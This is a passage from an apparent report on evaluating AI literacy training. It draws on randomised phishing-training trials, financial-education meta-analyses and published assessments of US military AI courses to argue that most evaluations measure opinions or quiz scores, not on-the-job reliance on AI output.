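Email security researchers can compare trained and untrained people at work, because employers test their own staff and some leave a randomly chosen group untrained. Researchers who study the lawyers' invented citations cannot make that comparison. Of the kinds of training that researchers have studied by measuring behavior on the job (the third Kirkpatrick level), security training is therefore the closest precedent for AI literacy courses.

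Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an infected file or typing a password into a fake website. In a simulated phishing campaign, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of these emails and records who clicks. An employee might get an email about a change to the leave policy, with a link to the new rules. If she clicks, she sees a page that identifies the email as a test and lists the signs she missed. Trainers call this embedded training because the lesson comes during ordinary work, straight after the mistake.

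### Eight months at an American health system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly tests of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The health system assigned each employee at random to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, which they either read or worked through by answering questions. In the fifth group, employees who clicked saw only an error message.

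Averaged over the ten fake emails, the four lesson groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group without lessons. If an organisation sent one such email to 1,000 people, it could expect about 120 clicks instead of 138. In a statistical model that adjusts for the type of email and other factors, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the lesson groups, with a confidence interval from 5% to 14%. The lessons therefore very probably reduced clicking, but only by a small amount.

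The email's topic affected clicking far more than the lessons did. The table shows four of the ten fake emails, and its last column averages the published rates of the four lesson groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
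| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If an employer had sent the vacation email in January and the login email in December, its click rate would have fallen from 31% to 3% without any training. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reported falling click rates but had no untrained comparison group, so easier-to-spot emails could explain the decline.

NIST, the American standards institute, has a Phish Scale for grading how hard a phishing email is to spot. In the research poster *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) reduce the scale to two factors, how closely the email resembles what the recipient deals with every day and how many cues give it away. They found that staff clicked more on emails rated harder on the scale. The vacation email would presumably rate as hard on the first factor, since nearly all employees take leave and expect to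 hear about it from their employer.

### Lessons that few people read

Embedded training reaches only people who click. In a typical month, about 10% of the health system's staff clicked, so the other 90% got no training from that month's test. But people who avoided one fake email could still need training. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked on at least one, including hundreds who avoided the first seven and clicked on the eighth.

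People who did reach a lesson ended more than half of their visits within 10 seconds and finished only 24% of the lessons.

The 1.7-point average difference therefore includes many people in the lesson groups who had not yet seen a lesson. At the start of the second month, only about a tenth of the people in those groups had seen one. The effect on those who had could be several times larger, but the employer's risk depends on the average over everyone.

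Ho and colleagues also examined the health system's compulsory annual security course, an online module with videos and quizzes that deals heavily with phishing. Employees took it at different times of year, so on the day of any test some had finished it within the past month and others almost a year before. If the course helped and its effect wore off, recently trained employees should have clicked less, but the odds of clicking barely changed with time since the course (by a factor of 0.998 for every 30 days).

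The flat line would also appear if the course's benefit never faded, because employees would be equally protected however long ago they took it. The researchers couldn't rule this out because all the employees had to take the course, which left no untrained group for comparison. But studies of security training have repeatedly found that knowledge fades within months, so a permanent benefit is unlikely.

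### Trained staff who clicked more

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a longer trial with a worse result. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the partner company, which had more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT, sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 people. A randomly chosen half were shown a page whenever they fell for one. It explained the cues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but they could close it without reading it.

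| | No lesson page | Lesson page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on fakes | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Dangerous actions, such as entering a password | 2,155 | 2,730 |
| People who clicked on two or more fakes | 647 | 801 |

The last row is the most informative, because a lesson can only affect what people do after their first mistake. Among people assigned to the lesson page, 24% more clicked again.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, and fewer remembered the page. Another possible explanation is that people who weren't shown the page never learned that the email was a test, so they worried that they had made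 a real mistake and took more care afterwards. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained group in San Diego wasn't told about the test either, and the lessons there still helped slightly.

A third large study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), supports some of these findings. It analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that an American university ran among 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of this gap comes from lasting differences between people, such as some being more prone to click. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the lesson that followed it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

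Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't show whether the lessons did harm or just failed to stop a bad habit from forming. The researchers favour the explanation that people grow bolder after a mistake that has no consequences. They found that staff who engaged with the lesson page were more likely to click again than staff who dismissed it.

Rozema and Davis (2025) came closest to repeating this work in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. They also concluded that the training was ineffective.

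### How long the skill lasts

The decline of security knowledge is easier to see in test results than in how people handle their email. In October 2018, a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees began sending its whole staff to a three- to four-hour tutorial on security, phishing and passwords. Instructors showed example emails, asked whether each was phishing, had someone in the room justify their answer and then explained the answer. This was closer to the practice the French pupils had than to reading a web page.

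In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020), employees who volunteered sorted 20 screenshots into phishing and genuine emails. Different employees took the test at different times, and the researchers kept data from 409 of them. The average d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of email apart, was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 straight afterwards and 1.60 four months later. After six and eight months, it was no longer significantly better than before the tutorial.

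The decision threshold (c) did not change significantly in that comparison, so the tutorial made people better at telling phishing from genuine mail without making them more suspicious of all mail. Few of the AI lessons in earlier trials had that effect.

The skill certainly declined after training, but the study can't establish in which month it disappeared, so the often-repeated conclusion that training wears off after six months is too strong. Each of the later groups had only 34 to 54 people. With groups that small, a remaining gain of 0.4 in d′ would probably not have been statistically significant, and the gain of 0.49 at four months only just was.

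A reminder six months after the tutorial helped other employees who had taken it. They got a text, a video or a set of interactive email examples, each taking a few minutes. Their average d′ was between 1.6 and 1.8 straight afterwards, and those the researchers could trace did about as well another six months later, though there were only 46 of them. Some reminders also made employees more suspicious of emails in general. Reinheimer and colleagues treated phishing as the signal, so a lower c means a greater readiness to call any email phishing. The value of c fell from 0.12 before the tutorial to −0.23 after the text and −0.43 after the interactive examples. The video did not change it significantly.

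This measures the volunteers' skill at recognising phishing, not their behaviour at work. They knew that the task was to find phishing, and the screenshots showed the address behind each link, which at work they would have had to look for. Their result is compatible with the flat line in San Diego, because someone can remain able to recognise a false link for months and still click on one when she isn't looking for it.

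### The best evidence for training

One encouraging result in the San Diego trial came from people who had fallen for a simulated phishing email and received a question-and-answer lesson. Those who finished the lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later simulations than those who didn't. If everyone finished such lessons and benefited equally, the average benefit would be about twice what Ho and colleagues measured.

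But nobody assigned people at random to finish a lesson. Those who answer every question after a mistake are probably more careful than those who close the page, and might have clicked less in any case. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem, but argue that if finishing were just a sign of a careful person, people who finished a lesson that only had to be read should also have done better than those who left it unfinished, and they did not.

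The people who finished the interactive lesson may have been more careful to begin with, which weakens the argument. They had to answer all the questions to finish, whereas finishing a page only required scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button. Only 16% of people finished the general version of the interactive lesson, compared with 33% for the page of general advice.

A fairer comparison is between the groups that the health system assigned at random. Averaged over the ten emails, people in the two interactive groups clicked 12.0% of the time and people in the two reading groups 12.1%, so the interactive lessons gave the employer no visible advantage. They could still have helped the few people who finished them, because an improvement among so few would hardly change the average.

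Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that neither compulsory lessons nor rewards make phishing training more effective. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) attributes the benefit of embedded training to the regular reminder that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the lesson because they lacked time and didn't find it useful. According to Ho and colleagues, people in this later trial who received lessons did no better than people who only got emails warning of consequences for future failures.

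Hydari and colleagues give the most specific advice on what lesson pages should say. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how the fake email had played on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the tendency to click again. Pages that marked the giveaway signs in the email slightly increased it. This is a reason to teach an action as well as a list of cues. But each of the 17 fake emails had its own lesson page, so a good result for one kind of page may partly reflect the email it was paired with.

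Evidence about actual breaches is scarcer. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which Ho and colleagues describe, found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on security training. Organisations that invest in training probably also invest in better software, so the training may not have caused the difference.

### Reporting as the better outcome

A click rate counts only failures, and people can avoid clicking for reasons unrelated to skill. In the campaigns at Hydari and colleagues' university that tracked whether emails were opened, staff opened only 35% of the simulated phishing emails. Most of the people who didn't click had not looked at the email. By contrast, reporting an email as suspicious requires someone to read it, doubt it and act.

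Reporting also protects other people, because one early report lets the IT department remove the email from every inbox. In Lain and colleagues' trial, about 10% of reports of fake phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. In the last five months, their reports would have led the company to 252 large real attacks, comprising 28,830 emails.

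The drawback is that employees also reported harmless emails, which made up 3,531 of the 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the test. Automatic filtering left the IT department with only about one or two to check by hand each day, so the company could accept reports based on slight suspicion.

Training's effect on reporting is less certain than its effect on clicking. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking a simulated phishing email and receiving the lesson raised the chance of reporting the next one by 0.8 percentage points, from an average rate of 5.6%. Rozema and Davis said on their poster that interactive lessons had increased reporting by 37%, but their full study did not support the poster's optimism about training.

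### From false emails to wrong summaries

People have to apply phishing training and AI literacy instruction under similar conditions. A fake email arrives once a month among hundreds of genuine ones, and a faulty AI summary may arrive after fifty sound ones, so checking almost never finds a problem. The work is also hurried. Hydari and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which multitasking made people much worse at detecting phishing, and the staff officer with an hour left is in much the same position.

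The phishing emails that are hardest to spot resemble the 70-tonne load limit, which fits the work she is doing and has nothing on the page to show that it is wrong. The vacation email was also plausible in context and had no visible signs of being fake, and lessons made almost no difference to how often people clicked on it.

The findings on annual training are the strongest warning for employers, many of whom will probably teach AI literacy the way they teach security, with a yearly online course and a record of who completed it. In San Diego, 84% of staff were up to date on their training on average, but being up to date had no connection with who clicked. The trials are weaker evidence about long practical workshops. Most people closed the phishing lessons within seconds, whereas the Lahore physicians spent 20 hours in training, and Ho and colleagues accept that live instruction tailored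 to a person's misunderstandings might work better.

Phishing training differs from AI literacy instruction in what people lose by being suspicious. Nobody needs a phishing email, so a lesson that only makes staff click less on unexpected links can count as a success, at least while they still open the genuine ones. The officer wants the AI summary, and it is usually right, so if officers accept AI output less often after a lesson, they could be under-relying on it. An evaluator who copied the phishing method and planted only errors would not detect this under-reliance.

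Phishing also differs from the officer's case in that an employee has to click to be caught, so distraction can protect her. The officer will pass on the wrong load limit unless she interrupts her work to open the annex.

Warnings on individual messages reduced clicking far more than any lesson did. In Lain and colleagues' trial, staff who saw a short warning on top of simulated phishing emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group without warnings. This fits the Lahore team's finding that cues beside a recommendation helped physicians. But the company put warnings only on simulated emails, so staff may have learned that a warning always meant a test.

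The benefits of reporting phishing emails carry over poorly to AI use, because thousands of employees may receive the same phishing email and only one has to notice it, while the officer may be the only person who reads her summary closely. An employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email also learns of the mistake within a second, and the officer rarely learns of hers that quickly.

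## What financial education did to financial behaviour

Financial education, like AI literacy instruction, teaches general principles, such as how interest compounds, and leaves people to apply them to decisions that may come years later. Phishing lessons, by contrast, try to stop people from doing one thing. Researchers have collected hundreds of results on financial education and still disagree about whether it changes what people do with their money.

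### One tenth of one per cent

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) pooled 201 studies from 168 papers. (Daniel Fernandes, a consumer researcher, is not the Fernandes who studied ChatGPT and law-school puzzles.) In 90 of the studies, researchers gave people financial education, such as a high-school class, a workshop, counselling or a newsletter, and then recorded how they handled matters such as saving, debt and retirement.

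Researchers in the other 111 studies tested what people already knew, without teaching them anything, and looked at whether high scorers managed their money better. A typical question is whether $100 left in an account at 20% interest a year will be worth more than $200, exactly $200 or less than $200 after five years.

On average, education explained about 0.1% of the variance in people's financial behaviour, while scores on knowledge tests explained about 1.8%. This gap widens when the studies are split by method.

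| Kind of study | Studies | Average correlation with behaviour | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught people chosen at random | 15 | 0.009 | 0.01% |
| Taught people, without random assignment | 75 | 0.034 | 0.12% |
| Tested knowledge, with a statistical method meant to isolate its effect | 24 | 0.070 | 0.49% |
| Tested knowledge, with ordinary regression | 87 | 0.153 | 2.3% |

The 15 randomised studies give the best evidence of cause and effect, and the confidence interval for their average effect (−0.004 to 0.022) includes zero. Mandatory attendance doesn't seem to explain the weak results, since courses that students chose did no better than compulsory ones.

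Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer also found that effects faded. They estimated that a 24-hour course no longer had a statistically significant effect on behaviour after about 18 months, and the abstract gives a limit of 20 months for even large courses. This resembles the decline in people's ability to recognise phishing emails, but the evidence is weaker. The estimate compares different courses that different researchers followed up at different times, and only 29 papers reported the delay between course and follow-up. An effect can also lose significance because few studies lasted long enough to detect it.

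### Knowing about money and learning about it in a course

People who know about money behave differently from people who don't, but teaching people about money hardly changes what they do. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer suspected that part of the difference comes from traits that make people both knowledgeable and prudent. For example, someone who likes to plan ahead probably reads about pensions and also saves for one. A course can teach someone else the same facts without making them more inclined to plan.

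Two surveys, one of 543 American adults and one of a nationally representative sample of 506, tested financial knowledge with 13 questions and asked about five behaviours, including whether respondents had an emergency fund. After adjustment for demographics, people with higher scores reported better behaviour on all five in both surveys. After further adjustment for four traits (skill with numbers, confidence in searching for financial information, the tendency to plan, and willingness to take investment risks), knowledge predicted only one of the five behaviours in the first survey and two in the second.

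In the representative sample, before adjusting for traits, each extra point on the test was associated with about 12% higher odds of having an emergency fund. After the adjustment, the increase was about 1%. Each extra point on a six-point planning scale was associated with more than double the odds.

These surveys can't prove that planning causes saving and knowledge doesn't. If learning about money makes people plan, and planning makes them save, then adjusting for planning hides a real effect of knowledge. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer accept that their data fit this explanation, and also the reverse, in which people learn about money because they have savings to manage. They claim only that earlier researchers left these traits out and so could easily have overestimated the effect of knowledge.

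The courses may also have taught too little to change behaviour. In the 12 papers that measured both knowledge and behaviour, courses explained only 0.44% of the variance in knowledge, compared with 2.25% for science and mathematics teaching in an older review. The typical course lasted about ten hours, while a test score reflects what people have learned about money over a lifetime, including from their own mistakes. If this is the main reason test scores predict behaviour better than courses do, longer or better courses would narrow the gap, but they wouldn't if the reason is that people who plan ahead are both well informed and thrifty.

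Surveys that relate knowledge of AI to reliance have the same problem. Suppose staff who score well on a company's AI test catch twice as many wrong summaries as those who score badly. The high scorers may be people who like looking things up, which would explain both their scores and the errors they catch. The staff officer won't necessarily start opening annexes if she learns the same facts in two days.

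Unmeasured traits could also make knowledge of AI look harmful, as they may have done in the aircraft task. So the financial research gives as much reason to doubt that a little knowledge is dangerous as to doubt that the good habits of knowledgeable people can be taught.

### Seventy-six randomised trials

Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*. They pooled 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants and found that courses improved both knowledge and behaviour on average, by amounts similar to those in other fields of education. They report that the result holds after allowing for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. The earlier working paper put the average effects at about 0.2 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.1 on behaviour.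 "Financial education works" is the blunter opening of a summary of the study by Lusardi's research centre, *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs*.

Of the two headline figures, 0.1% is a share of variance and 0.1 standard deviations is a difference between the taught and untaught groups. When the groups are the same size, that difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variance. The more favourable estimate would therefore also sound negligible if stated as a share of variance.

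Effect sizes are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people would save for emergencies without a course, and that people's readiness to save follows a bell curve. A course that raised everyone's readiness by 0.1 standard deviations would increase the number of savers to 54. By the same conversion, the 2013 average for all 90 teaching studies gives about 53 savers, and the average for the 15 randomised ones gives 51. For a behaviour that only 10 in 100 people would otherwise adopt, an effect of 0.1 adds about two people.

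Four more savers in every 100 people could easily justify a cheap course that reaches a whole country. The phishing lessons in San Diego had an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations on the same scale. Neither effect would be large enough for a commander who needs every wrong load limit caught.

The two analyses still disagree by more than rounding, and several things can explain why:

- **Studies.** Most of the 2013 studies had no random assignment, and Kaiser and colleagues used only studies that did. This alone doesn't explain their larger effect, because randomised studies had the smallest effects in 2013. Kaiser and colleagues had about five times as many of them, so the newer trials must have added something.
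- **Weighting.** Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer gave each study weight according to its precision, as if all the courses had the same true effect. A few very large studies can then dominate the average. Their own statistical test showed that effects varied between studies far more than chance would produce. Kaiser and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ from course to course, which gives smaller studies more influence.
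- **Length and timing.** In the 2013 analysis, each extra hour of teaching went with a correlation 0.0032 higher at the average delay. Ten more hours would add about as much as the whole average effect, so two collections of courses with different lengths or follow-up times can give quite different averages.

Giving small studies more influence can overstate the average effect. In the 2013 collection, they reported larger effects, possibly because small studies that found nothing went unpublished. This makes Kaiser and colleagues' check for publication bias important, though such checks can only estimate what the missing studies would have shown.

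Neither side's result simply reflects its interests. The National Endowment for Financial Education, an American non-profit that supports such teaching, paid for the 2013 study. Lusardi, who has spent much of her career promoting financial literacy, helped run an experiment that casts doubt on the usual ways of showing that a course works.

### Saving more and deciding better

Most studies of financial education count a change in one direction, such as more saving or less debt, as an improvement. But a course that persuades everyone to save more will help people who save too little and may hurt those who already save enough. Counting every rejected AI answer as a success would be a similar mistake in a study of reliance.

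Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, measured mistakes directly. They asked people how much they would pay today for the proceeds of an investment, described by its interest rate. For example, money that earns 2% a day, compounded daily, roughly doubles in 36 days. They also asked the same people how much they would pay for a plainly stated sum on the same future date, without telling them that the two offers were worth the same. Someone who understands compound interest will name the same price for both. The gap between the two prices measures the person's mistake, regardless of how much they like to save.

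Participants then received a lesson on compound interest based on a popular investment book, either with or without practice questions and individual feedback. Both versions raised scores on a knowledge test by about the same amount. Both also led people to value compound-interest investments more, again to a similar degree, which would normally count as a success because people tend to underestimate how fast such investments grow. But only the version with practice and feedback reduced the average mistake in these valuations.

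Without practice, the lesson generally raised people's valuations, even among those who had already valued the investments too highly. Its effect was much like that of a warning that shifts people's decision threshold without improving their ability to tell good choices from bad, except that the lesson made them more eager to invest.

The researchers then tested the rhetoric and the teaching in the no-practice lesson separately. One version kept the rhetoric, such as the claim that Albert Einstein called compound interest the most powerful force in the universe, and dropped most of the teaching. It changed people's valuations about as much as the full lesson did but barely affected test scores. Another version kept the teaching and dropped the rhetoric. It raised test scores but largely failed to change valuations. The full lesson had therefore changed people's knowledge and behaviour for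 separate reasons.

An AI course could easily produce the same pattern. The slides on how language models work would improve the officer's quiz score, and the story of the lawyers in the Avianca case would make her warier of every summary. As with the role-play lesson, an evaluator who saw both changes might conclude that understanding had made her more careful.

This was a laboratory experiment with small sums, but Ambuehl and colleagues doubt that people would think harder about a pension. They cite a survey of non-teaching staff at the University of Southern California in which 58% had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and how to invest it.

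### Nine years after a school course in Brazil

Few studies of financial education follow people for more than a year. *The Long-Term Impact of High School Financial Education* (Bruhn, Garber and colleagues, 2024) followed Brazilian pupils for up to nine years. In 2010, 892 public high schools in six states joined a trial, and a randomly chosen half received textbooks and teacher training. Over 17 months, teachers worked the material into ordinary subjects such as mathematics and Portuguese, and pupils did tasks such as drawing up a household budget with their parents.

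At the end of the course, pupils who had taken it scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a financial test and were more likely to save and keep a budget. They were also more likely to use expensive credit, such as credit cards, and to be behind on repayments.

The later results came from records at Brazil's central bank, not from former pupils' own reports, and showed that the effect on credit had reversed.

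| Outcome, five to nine years after the course | Untaught | Taught |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card debt | 23% | 21.6% |
| Use of overdrafts | 11% | 10.1% |
| Loans with late repayments | 15% | 14.1% |

The differences in card debt and overdrafts were as large eight or nine years after the course as after five to seven. Former pupils of the schools that taught the course were also slightly more likely to own a registered small business (7.6% against 6.9%) and slightly less likely to have a formal job.

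Each of these effects is about 0.03 standard deviations, a third of Kaiser and colleagues' average, or about one person in 100. They are small enough for Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer to call negligible, but they did not disappear within 20 months, and only a trial with thousands of participants could have detected them.

Bruhn and colleagues suggest that pupils experimented with credit while the purchases were small and learned that borrowing this way was a bad idea, but they have no data to test this. They had earlier pointed to the textbooks, which gave clear directions to save and budget but only set out the pros and cons of buying on credit. Pupils followed the directions but were less consistent where the books only raised awareness. This fits the finding from phishing training that urging people to report suspicious emails worked better than pointing out the signs of one. It is a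 bad sign for AI courses that aim at "awareness".

The researchers could match only 45% of the pupils to official records, because they needed a name and age that identified one person. The matched pupils had shown much the same short-term effects as the full group, which is reassuring. But Bruhn and colleagues published the first version of the follow-up in July 2022, a year before the study's registry entry, so nobody can use the registration to check which outcomes they had planned to examine.

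### Teaching just before the decision

If knowledge fades, a short lesson just before a decision may change behaviour as much as a long course well before it. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer estimate that six hours of teaching right before people act has the same effect as 18 hours ten months earlier, and one hour the same effect as 12. They call for "just-in-time" education tied to a particular decision, such as choosing a mortgage. People who are about to use a lesson have a reason to pay attention and little time to forget it, and they don't have to recognise years later that a classroom principle applies to their decision.

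The argument is plausible, but these figures come from the same comparison between courses as the estimate of fading, not from a trial that gave the same lesson to some people just before a decision and to others long before. The courses with short delays may have differed in other ways, for instance by aiming at a simpler behaviour that people could carry out at once.

The effects of Brazil's course were still present nine years later, and its timing roughly fits the case for late teaching. Before high school, 6% of pupils had an account with a bank or other financial institution. This rose to 41% by the end of the course and 79% two years later. The pupils learned about credit just as banks began to offer it to them, so they could use the lessons before forgetting them. Habits formed in those first years may have lasted after pupils forgot the details of the course.

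For an AI course, the equivalent moment would be the day the officer first gets access to a summarising tool. She would learn to open the annex while she was still working out how to use the summaries, before fifty good ones had convinced her that she didn't need to. She would have to remember the lesson for six months if the course came that much earlier, or break a habit of skipping the annex if it came that much later.

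After that first day, just-in-time teaching becomes harder to arrange. People choose a mortgage only a few times in their lives, and the bank knows the date in advance, so someone can teach them the week before. Several times a day, the officer decides whether to accept an AI summary. A lesson before each decision would become a constant warning that she would probably stop reading. Her headquarters could still choose the rarer occasions that matter most, such as the start of an exercise or the first engineering report of a deployment, and spend ten minutes teaching her where to find load limits and how summaries get them wrong.

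Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer also discuss ways of helping people without teaching them, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. These defaults work best when nearly everyone needs the same thing. When needs differ, people have to know enough to choose for themselves, and the researchers see a use for specific teaching close to the time of the decision. An order that every figure in a brief carry a page reference works as a default because it suits every brief. An officer following it will open the annex, but she still has to know that she needs the limit for tracked vehicles.

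## How military AI courses have been assessed

The US armed forces have given AI tools to more than a million people, including staff who write and summarise documents, and they teach some of these people how the tools work. Evaluators of military AI courses have mostly collected opinions, quiz scores and attendance figures, whereas researchers counted clicks to assess phishing lessons and read credit records to assess Brazil's school course. The programmes described below are American, though British and other allied officers attended some of them. None of their evaluators has reported whether graduates accept or reject AI output at work.

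### From small pilots to a tool for everyone

The Defense Department published an AI Education Strategy in 2020, and its first pilot course taught 84 staff who work on acquisition, the buying of equipment and services. The department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center also ran an early nine-week programme on AI ethics for 15 of its own people, according to MeriTalk. The center later worked with MIT on pilots that ranged from general AI courses to a coding boot camp. It hoped to pass the material to other defence institutions by 2023 to reach up to hundreds of thousands of people, ExecutiveGov reports.

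In December 2025 the department reversed the order and released the tool before most people had any training. Its GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million users, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), while 50,000 people, about one for every 30 users, had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. That figure may include people who have logged in only once, since an earlier official count for the platform was of "unique users".

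When asked about the risk of mistakes, Michael said the platform had guardrails and compared its rules to those for a web browser, which staff could also misuse. The comparison covers what people ask for, such as forbidden searches, but not the officer's problem, which is a permitted request that produces a wrong answer.

Much of the training aims to get people to use the tools. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said at the launch that the free sessions were "designed to build confidence in using AI". AFLCMC's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base where facilitators showed how to build an assistant that answers from one authoritative document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. Working from the right source could reduce the assistant's errors, but it might also make people less inclined to open the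 source themselves. Confidence is a poor target because it can rise without understanding, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

All Marines must complete a 45-minute online course by 31 December 2026, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). Experts discuss AI policy and uses in interview-style segments. A spokesman said the course would promote awareness of AI, not technical expertise. It resembles San Diego's yearly online security module, whose completion records did not predict who clicked on phishing links. The National Guard leaves AI training to individual states, according to NGAUS, the Guard's association.

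### What evaluators collected

In an 18-month pilot, 230 Air and Space Force personnel took courses that MIT had put together for leaders, developers and ordinary users of AI. According to MIT News' *Program teaches US Air Force personnel the fundamentals of AI*, the researchers found the approach effective and well received. They interviewed and surveyed learners and staff, and asked MIT faculty to look for gaps in the teaching. Learners liked hands-on work and wanted more examples from their daily jobs. These findings are useful for improving a course, but the conclusion that the approach was effective rests largely on learners' opinions of it.

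For the second round, the MIT team was designing knowledge checks for the online courses, mainly to keep learners engaged. The team also reported that military leaders, some of whom had doubted that AI training was worth the time, had a different mindset by the end of the pilot. This is a change in attitude towards training, and it does not show how those leaders treat AI-written text.

In *Scenario-based Emerging Technologies Workshop for Military Leaders*, Bagiati, Kennedy and colleagues describe a four-day MIT event in June 2023 for 60 leaders, including officers from allied and NATO countries. AI was one of three technologies covered, and participants filled in self-assessment questionnaires before and after. The organisers wanted leaders to see new technologies as a potential friend rather than a foe. An evaluator with that goal would count a warmer attitude as a success, even if it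 only made people more willing to accept AI output, right or wrong.

The Army's AI Technicians course has been assessed more thoroughly. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the course trained 59 Army employees in its first four years, full-time and in person, and grew from 16 weeks to 32. Graduates maintain AI systems and build them into other software, so the course is specialist training rather than AI literacy instruction in the strict sense. Trainees were tested on their knowledge and skills at the start and end of each term, and they rated their confidence in doing the tasks the course taught. Test scores and confidence ratings both rose during the term.

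Scores also rose from year to year, but Savelka and colleagues caution against comparing the years because the content kept changing. The Army had also begun to choose more technically able trainees, which could raise the scores even if the teaching did not improve.

Officers' schools have published less. In July 2025 the School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains Army planners, ran a three-day AI module with ten and a half hours in the classroom. Six students from the previous class had designed it. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025), written by a teacher at the school, contains comments from students and staff but no scores. One major had doubted AI and changed his mind by the end of the first day. A British major became convinced that AI would affect everything he does. The school then decided to add more AI teaching, based on what it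 thought students had gained.

Two other exercises provide more evidence about the tool than about the teaching. In one, a two-week practicum, 61 students played the staff of an infantry division, helped by an AI agent with access to the same doctrine and orders. The organisers concluded in Small Wars Journal (2026) that AI can be a powerful partner for a staff "when properly resourced".

The other was a one-day wargame at the Command and General Staff College. In a wargame, a staff tests a plan by working out turn by turn how the enemy would respond. Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that 32 students took part, after the college had given students and staff two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding the AI's outputs. The students typed their plan into an AI agent, which returned about a page and a half on what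 would happen next. They reviewed this, sent back clarifications and went on to the next turn.

They finished nine turns of about 20 minutes each, compared with about two turns in a day of an ordinary wargame with dice. An article in Small Wars Journal on what appears to be the same wargame says that teams working in parallel without AI completed one or two turns in the same period. It also treats the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the agent ran many simulated outcomes within each one.

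These figures measure how fast the agent worked. Students had learned how to override it, but neither article reports how often they did. Counting their mistakes would have been hard because an imaginary battle has no true outcome to compare with the agent's version. The instructors could still have counted factual errors, such as a wrong range for a gun.

One of the students who built the agent, Captain Regina Ebell, said she had learned not to accept the first answer and to treat AI as a partner to guide, "not a magic box". She said she did this by refining her prompts. The officer could refine her prompts in the same way and still not find out what the annex says.

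The table places each programme on the Kirkpatrick levels according to its published evidence. A head count falls below the first level.

| Programme | People | Published evidence | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil training | 50,000 sign-ups | Demand for places | None |
| Marine Corps online course | All Marines | A deadline for completion | None |
| Staff college wargame | 32 | Turns completed with the agent | None; describes the tool |
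| Division staff practicum | 61 | Organisers' view of the agent | None; describes the tool |
| School of Advanced Military Studies | One class | Comments from students and staff | Reaction |
| MIT pilot for the Air and Space Forces | 230 | Interviews and questionnaires | Reaction |
| MIT workshop for leaders | 60 | Self-assessments before and after | Reaction and self-rated learning |
| Army AI Technicians | 59 | Tests and confidence ratings | Learning |
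| Navy robotics course | 26 | Quizzes, tests and practical tasks | Learning |

Kahn and colleagues recorded how West Point cadets responded to wrong AI advice about aircraft, but their study compared cadets with civilians and did not evaluate a course.

### The Navy robotics course

The Navy's evaluation is the only one in the table that compared several ways of testing what trainees had learned. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University describe it in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*. They were developing a six-week course for enlisted sailors who operate and maintain robots, and they taught it to 13 people in mid-2024 and another 13 in March 2025. Only five of the first 13 were in the Navy, and the other eight came from local community colleges.

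After working with robots for at least two weeks, trainees took six AI modules covering what AI can and cannot do, data, limits and troubleshooting, hardware, computer vision, and ethics. The researchers had also written modules on language models and on decision support under uncertainty, but left them out because these topics mattered less to robot operators, though a staff officer who reads machine-written summaries would need those two most.

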